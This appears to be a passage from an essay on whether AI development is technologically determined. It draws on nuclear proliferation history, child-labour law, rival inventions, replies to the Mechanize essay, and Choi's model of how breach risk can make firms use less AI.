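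A lever exists only if governance also depends on something that capability doesn't settle. Call this *Z*, so that *G* = *g*(*C*, *Z*). It might be a law, an alliance or the views of voters. A small change in *Z* then changes impact by about

Δ*I* ≈ (∂*f*/∂*G*) × (∂*g*/∂*Z*) × Δ*Z*.

The trials in schools and clinics measure ∂*f*/∂*G*, how much governance arrangements change a capability's effects. The dispute about competition is over ∂*g*/∂*Z*, whether anything besides capability can change those arrangements. If either derivative is zero, governance offers no way to change the effects of a given capability.

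A determinist can reply that capability settles *Z* too, for example by determining which laws a country can sustain. In that case, countries with the same capability and similar rivals should end up with the same arrangements. If their arrangements stay different for decades, the strict form of the argument is false. But the difference might be an accident, so people would still have to show that someone could choose it.

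### How long can a country hold out?

Countries that fall behind do so gradually, and some much faster than others. Suppose two countries start with equal economies. One grows by a share *a* each year and the other by a smaller share *b*. The first is twice as large as the second after

*t* = ln 2 / ln((1 + *a*) / (1 + *b*))

years. In these invented cases, the rival always adopts the technology without restrictions.

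| What the slower country does | Its growth | Its rival's growth | Years until the rival is twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a useful technology | 3% | 5% | 36 |
| Refuses a revolutionary technology | 3% | 20% | 4.5 |
| Uses the revolutionary technology under rules that slow growth slightly | 19% | 20% | 83 |

If AI is as powerful as Barnett and colleagues expect, a country that refuses it will fall behind within one or two election cycles, but a country that uses it with moderately expensive safeguards can keep them for most of a century. The competitive pressure depends on what an arrangement costs, and some arrangements may cost nothing. For instance, after buying robots, German plants with works councils had faster productivity growth than plants without councils.

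The calculation is least reliable for military technology. A country can lose a war long before its rival's economy is twice as large. If a lead of a few months in AI made one army unbeatable, even safeguards that slowed development only slightly might seem too risky to its opponents. The competition argument is therefore strongest for weapons and much weaker for chatbots in schools.

### The bomb that most countries did not build

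Nuclear weapons are a fair test because Barnett and colleagues chose them as their example of a technology with no substitute. In 1960 the British politician Denis Healey expressed the determinist view when he wrote that no country had so far resisted making atomic weapons once it was physically able to. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) quotes him in a review of six decades of proliferation forecasts, most of which were far too high.

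| Forecast | What it predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Robert McNamara, US defence secretary, 1963 | At least eight new nuclear states within a decade, on top of the existing four | Two new ones by 1973: China and, it is generally thought, Israel |
| President John F. Kennedy, 1963 | 15 to 25 nuclear states in the 1970s | Seven or eight by 1980 |
| Leonard Beaton, a British analyst, 1966 | Up to 32 nuclear states by 1995 | About eight in 1995 |

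Yusuf describes Kennedy's figure as the number of *new* nuclear states, but History News Network quotes Kennedy as speaking of a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had the weapons. Even on this lower reading, the figure was much too high. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, count nine nuclear-armed states in January 2026.

Of the eight candidates McNamara named, China, India, Israel and South Africa eventually built nuclear weapons, though South Africa later dismantled its own. Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never did. Canada had been able to build them since 1957, according to estimates that Beaton and John Maddox published in 1962, so Healey was probably wrong even when he wrote.

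Yusuf attributes the early errors partly to forecasters who considered whether countries could build a bomb but paid too little attention to whether they wanted one. Many American allies didn't, because the United States had promised to defend them. In the notation above, Sweden and India had much the same *C* but ended up with a different *G*. American protection was part of *Z* for Japan and West Germany, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, became part of *Z* for most of the world. The forecasts may also have alarmed governments into supporting the treaty, which would have made the forecasts less accurate.

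A determinist could fairly answer that West Germany did not go without nuclear weapons, because American ones protected it. The countries in the most dangerous rivalries mostly did build the bomb, and no treaty led the United States or the Soviet Union to give it up. Competition seems to have ensured that some countries would have nuclear weapons, while alliances and treaties strongly influenced how many did.

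People have also limited how they use nuclear weapons. No country has exploded one in war since 1945. The world had roughly 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,187 now, according to Kristensen and Korda. The total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads. The number available for use rose by about 130 in 2025.

### Stopping, delaying and changing the use

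The other cases in the Mechanize essay look different depending on whether the aim was to stop a technology, delay it or change how people used it.

Human cloning comes closest to being a technology that people have stopped. Many countries ban it, although the United Nations has only a non-binding declaration against it. Barnett and colleagues reply that it has been feasible for only about one generation, and that it would take decades or centuries to give a country much advantage. They are probably right that countries have had little temptation to clone people, so cloning is weak evidence for either side about what happens when the temptation is strong.

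Barnett and colleagues' two best cases are failed attempts to keep a technology from spreading. In the early nineteenth century, Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but people smuggled the designs out and industries grew up elsewhere in Europe and in the United States. In the 1990s, American officials restricted encryption and promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have let them read encrypted messages. Barnett and colleagues say that these efforts collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet.

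Both controls failed to stop the technology, but Barnett and colleagues don't estimate how long either delayed it. For AI, the length of the delay is more useful to know than whether the control eventually failed. A five-year delay would be a great success for a health service that needed 18 months to replace its equipment, even if a government that wanted to keep the capability from criminals forever would consider it a failure. Encryption is also more like an open-weight model than a model on a company's own servers, since anyone with a copy of the program could pass it on.

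Governments have been better at changing how people use a technology. While the ban on machinery exports was still in force, Parliament passed the Factory Act of 1833, which stopped most textile mills from employing children under nine and limited the hours of older children. Mill owners warned that foreign competitors would benefit, but the British cotton industry kept growing for decades, using the same kind of machines and employing fewer small children.

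We also can't infer much about how a technology will be used from the fact that several people invented it at once. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of making aluminium in 1886. Without Hall, aluminium would still have become cheap at about the same time. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. No single inventor could have prevented the telephone, but it could still be owned in different ways. In Britain the Post Office took over almost the whole network in 1912, while private companies ran the telephones in the United States.

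### Replies to Mechanize

Drago replies to the Mechanize view in *Technocalvinism*, whose title compares it to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides in advance who will be saved. Drago points out that Barnett and colleagues begin with a claim about technology in general and later narrow it to technologies with a decisive advantage. He says the narrower claim can't be tested, because they can explain away any technology that people didn't develop by saying its advantage wasn't decisive.

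This criticism is fair to how they treat cloning but less fair to the claim itself, which people could test by agreeing beforehand which technologies count as decisive. Any such list would include nuclear weapons, where the result was mixed.

Drago also disputes that societies converge. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but didn't use them for transport, even though handcarts need no animals. This shows that a society can leave a useful invention alone for centuries. But the Spanish conquered the Aztecs within a few years of arriving, with help from local allies. Dafoe would say that the Aztecs were free to choose because they were isolated, and that competition ended that freedom, as it did in Japan.

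Drago's best example is renewable energy. Solar and wind power were once far too expensive to compete with coal, but governments subsidised them until they became cheap. Barnett and colleagues accept that people can restrict a technology when it has a good substitute, and in this case people created the substitute deliberately. Drago wants investors and engineers to do the same with AI that assists workers. He expects high demand, because people will pay for tools that keep them employed, and he thinks talented researchers have influence because companies can't easily replace them. Drago too has a commercial interest, since he co-founded the start-up Workshop Labs.

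Dafoe is more doubtful about this kind of steering, because someone has to find two technical paths that would both work, predict where each will lead, and pick the better one before market competition determines which one is adopted. He still thinks it is worth trying, particularly with safety measures that companies would otherwise develop too late. His example is the seat belt, which engineers could have invented before the car. A seat belt is a much easier case than an alternative to automation, because it makes the car safer without replacing it.

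In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller replies to the essay but largely shares the determinist view. Keller believes that how a society produces things strongly influences its character, and sees this as a reason to worry about AI, since governments that no longer need people's work may treat them worse. Keller accepts the essay's metaphor that water runs downhill, but points out that much of it is in clouds, lakes and glaciers, and that some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years.

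The more practical part of the reply is that even an inevitable outcome can be reached by different routes. Keller thinks the British Empire was bound to break up. But the American colonies fought a war, Canada and Australia gained power gradually, and in India the end of British rule displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. An observer in 1750 who correctly predicted independence for all of them would have missed nearly everything that mattered to the people involved. Similarly, two countries could both automate most work by 2060, one after 30 years of preparation and the other after three.

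Keller objects to Barnett and colleagues treating speed as harmless because the destination is fixed. Faster progress leaves less time to prepare, so they need to show that the benefits of arriving early outweigh the lost preparation time. Keller doesn't conclude that slower is always better. Delaying self-driving cars, for example, would lead to more deaths if they are safer than human drivers.

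### When better AI leads a firm to use less

The competition argument assumes that as AI improves, firms will want to use more of it. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, shows mathematically how the opposite can happen. In Choi's model, a firm chooses how widely to use AI, *α*, and how much to spend on security, *d*. Its profit is

(*θ* + *μ*)*α* − *α*²/2 − [*α*/(*α* + *d*)] × *λαθ* − *d*.

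- (*θ* + *μ*)*α* is the benefit of using AI, where *θ* is the AI's capability and *μ* is how ready the firm is to use it.
- *α*²/2 is the cost of reorganising work, which grows faster as the firm uses AI more widely.
- *α*/(*α* + *d*) is the chance of a security breach, and *λαθ* is the damage if one occurs. A high *λ* means that breaches are expensive.
- *d* is the spending on security.

Choi assumes that damage rises with capability because firms give better AI more access to their data and more authority to act before they have learned to control it. In a 2026 survey that Choi cites, 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than they needed. The survey doesn't show that more capable agents got more privileges, so that link remains an assumption.

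If the firm chooses its security spending well, and *λθ* is greater than 1, its best level of AI use is

*α*\* = *θ* + *μ* + 1 − 2√(*λθ*).

The benefit of better AI grows in proportion to *θ*, while the burden of security grows with the square root of *θ*, which rises steeply at first and then flattens out. So when breaches are expensive enough (*λ* above 1), better AI at first reduces the best level of use, and raises it only once *θ* exceeds *λ*. Choi calls this the deployment paradox.

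The table uses *μ* = 2 and Choi's values for retail and healthcare, which reflect the average cost of a data breach in each industry. The last row applies the same formula to a hospital that has halved the damage from a breach.

| Best level of AI use when capability is | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail (*λ* = 0.71) | 2.15 | 2.29 | 2.62 | 3.63 | 4.23 |
| Healthcare (*λ* = 2) | 1.50 | 1.17 | 1.00 | 1.34 | 1.68 |
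| Healthcare with half the damage (*λ* = 1) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.17 | 3.00 | 3.53 |

As capability rises from 0.5 to 2, the shop uses more AI and the ordinary hospital uses a third less. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of what real hospitals do. But the model includes a plausible *Z*, because the damage from a breach depends partly on how a hospital divides up its network and what it lets an AI agent access, and the agent's capability doesn't determine either. A hospital with better controls can also use more AI profitably, so in this case competition might reward caution.

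But the firm in Choi's model has no competitors, and Choi acknowledges that rivals could weaken the result. With the same figures, a hospital with *λ* = 2 makes a profit of 1.13 with an AI system of capability 0.5, but only 0.50 if it upgrades to one of capability 2. Without competitors, it would keep the old system until it could get one with a capability above 4.5. But if patients prefer hospitals with the latest AI, and keeping the old system would reduce the hospital's profit by more than 0.63, it will upgrade anyway and accept the extra risk.

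Even a firm without rivals may use too much AI, because it ignores the harm a breach does to others. In Choi's figures for finance, a firm's best level of use is 1.84 at capability 2. The best level for society is 0.26 if breaches cost outsiders as much as they cost the firm, and a regulator can limit the use of AI but can't improve the firm's security.

### Changing the terms of competition

Jan Kulveit, whose work on gradual disempowerment appeared earlier, objects that the Mechanize argument takes humanity's poor coordination for granted. He argues that people could get better at acting together, perhaps with the help of AI, and then deliberately choose which technologies to pursue. He sees a race between those building tools for coordination and those making human labour worthless. He doesn't show that the first group will win, and some who share his worries think it will lose.

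Within one country, though, governments routinely change the terms of competition. A hospital that limits what its AI agents can do may lose patients to one that doesn't, but if the law requires the same limits of every hospital, none of them loses patients to another by complying. The Factory Act worked this way for British mills, which competed mainly with each other. A government that regulates a company and its rivals can therefore have plenty of choice even when the company has none.

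No government has that power over rival states, so they have to rely on agreements that any of them can leave. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted more than 50 years, but New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. An agreement on AI could be harder to verify than either, because inspectors can count missiles but can't easily tell what a data centre is computing.

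A country in a race still has some freedom to act alone. In June 2026, the United States forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models for 18 days, despite American fears of falling behind China. That restriction was short and required little sacrifice, so we can't infer from it whether a government would hold back its country's best model for 18 months while a rival caught up.
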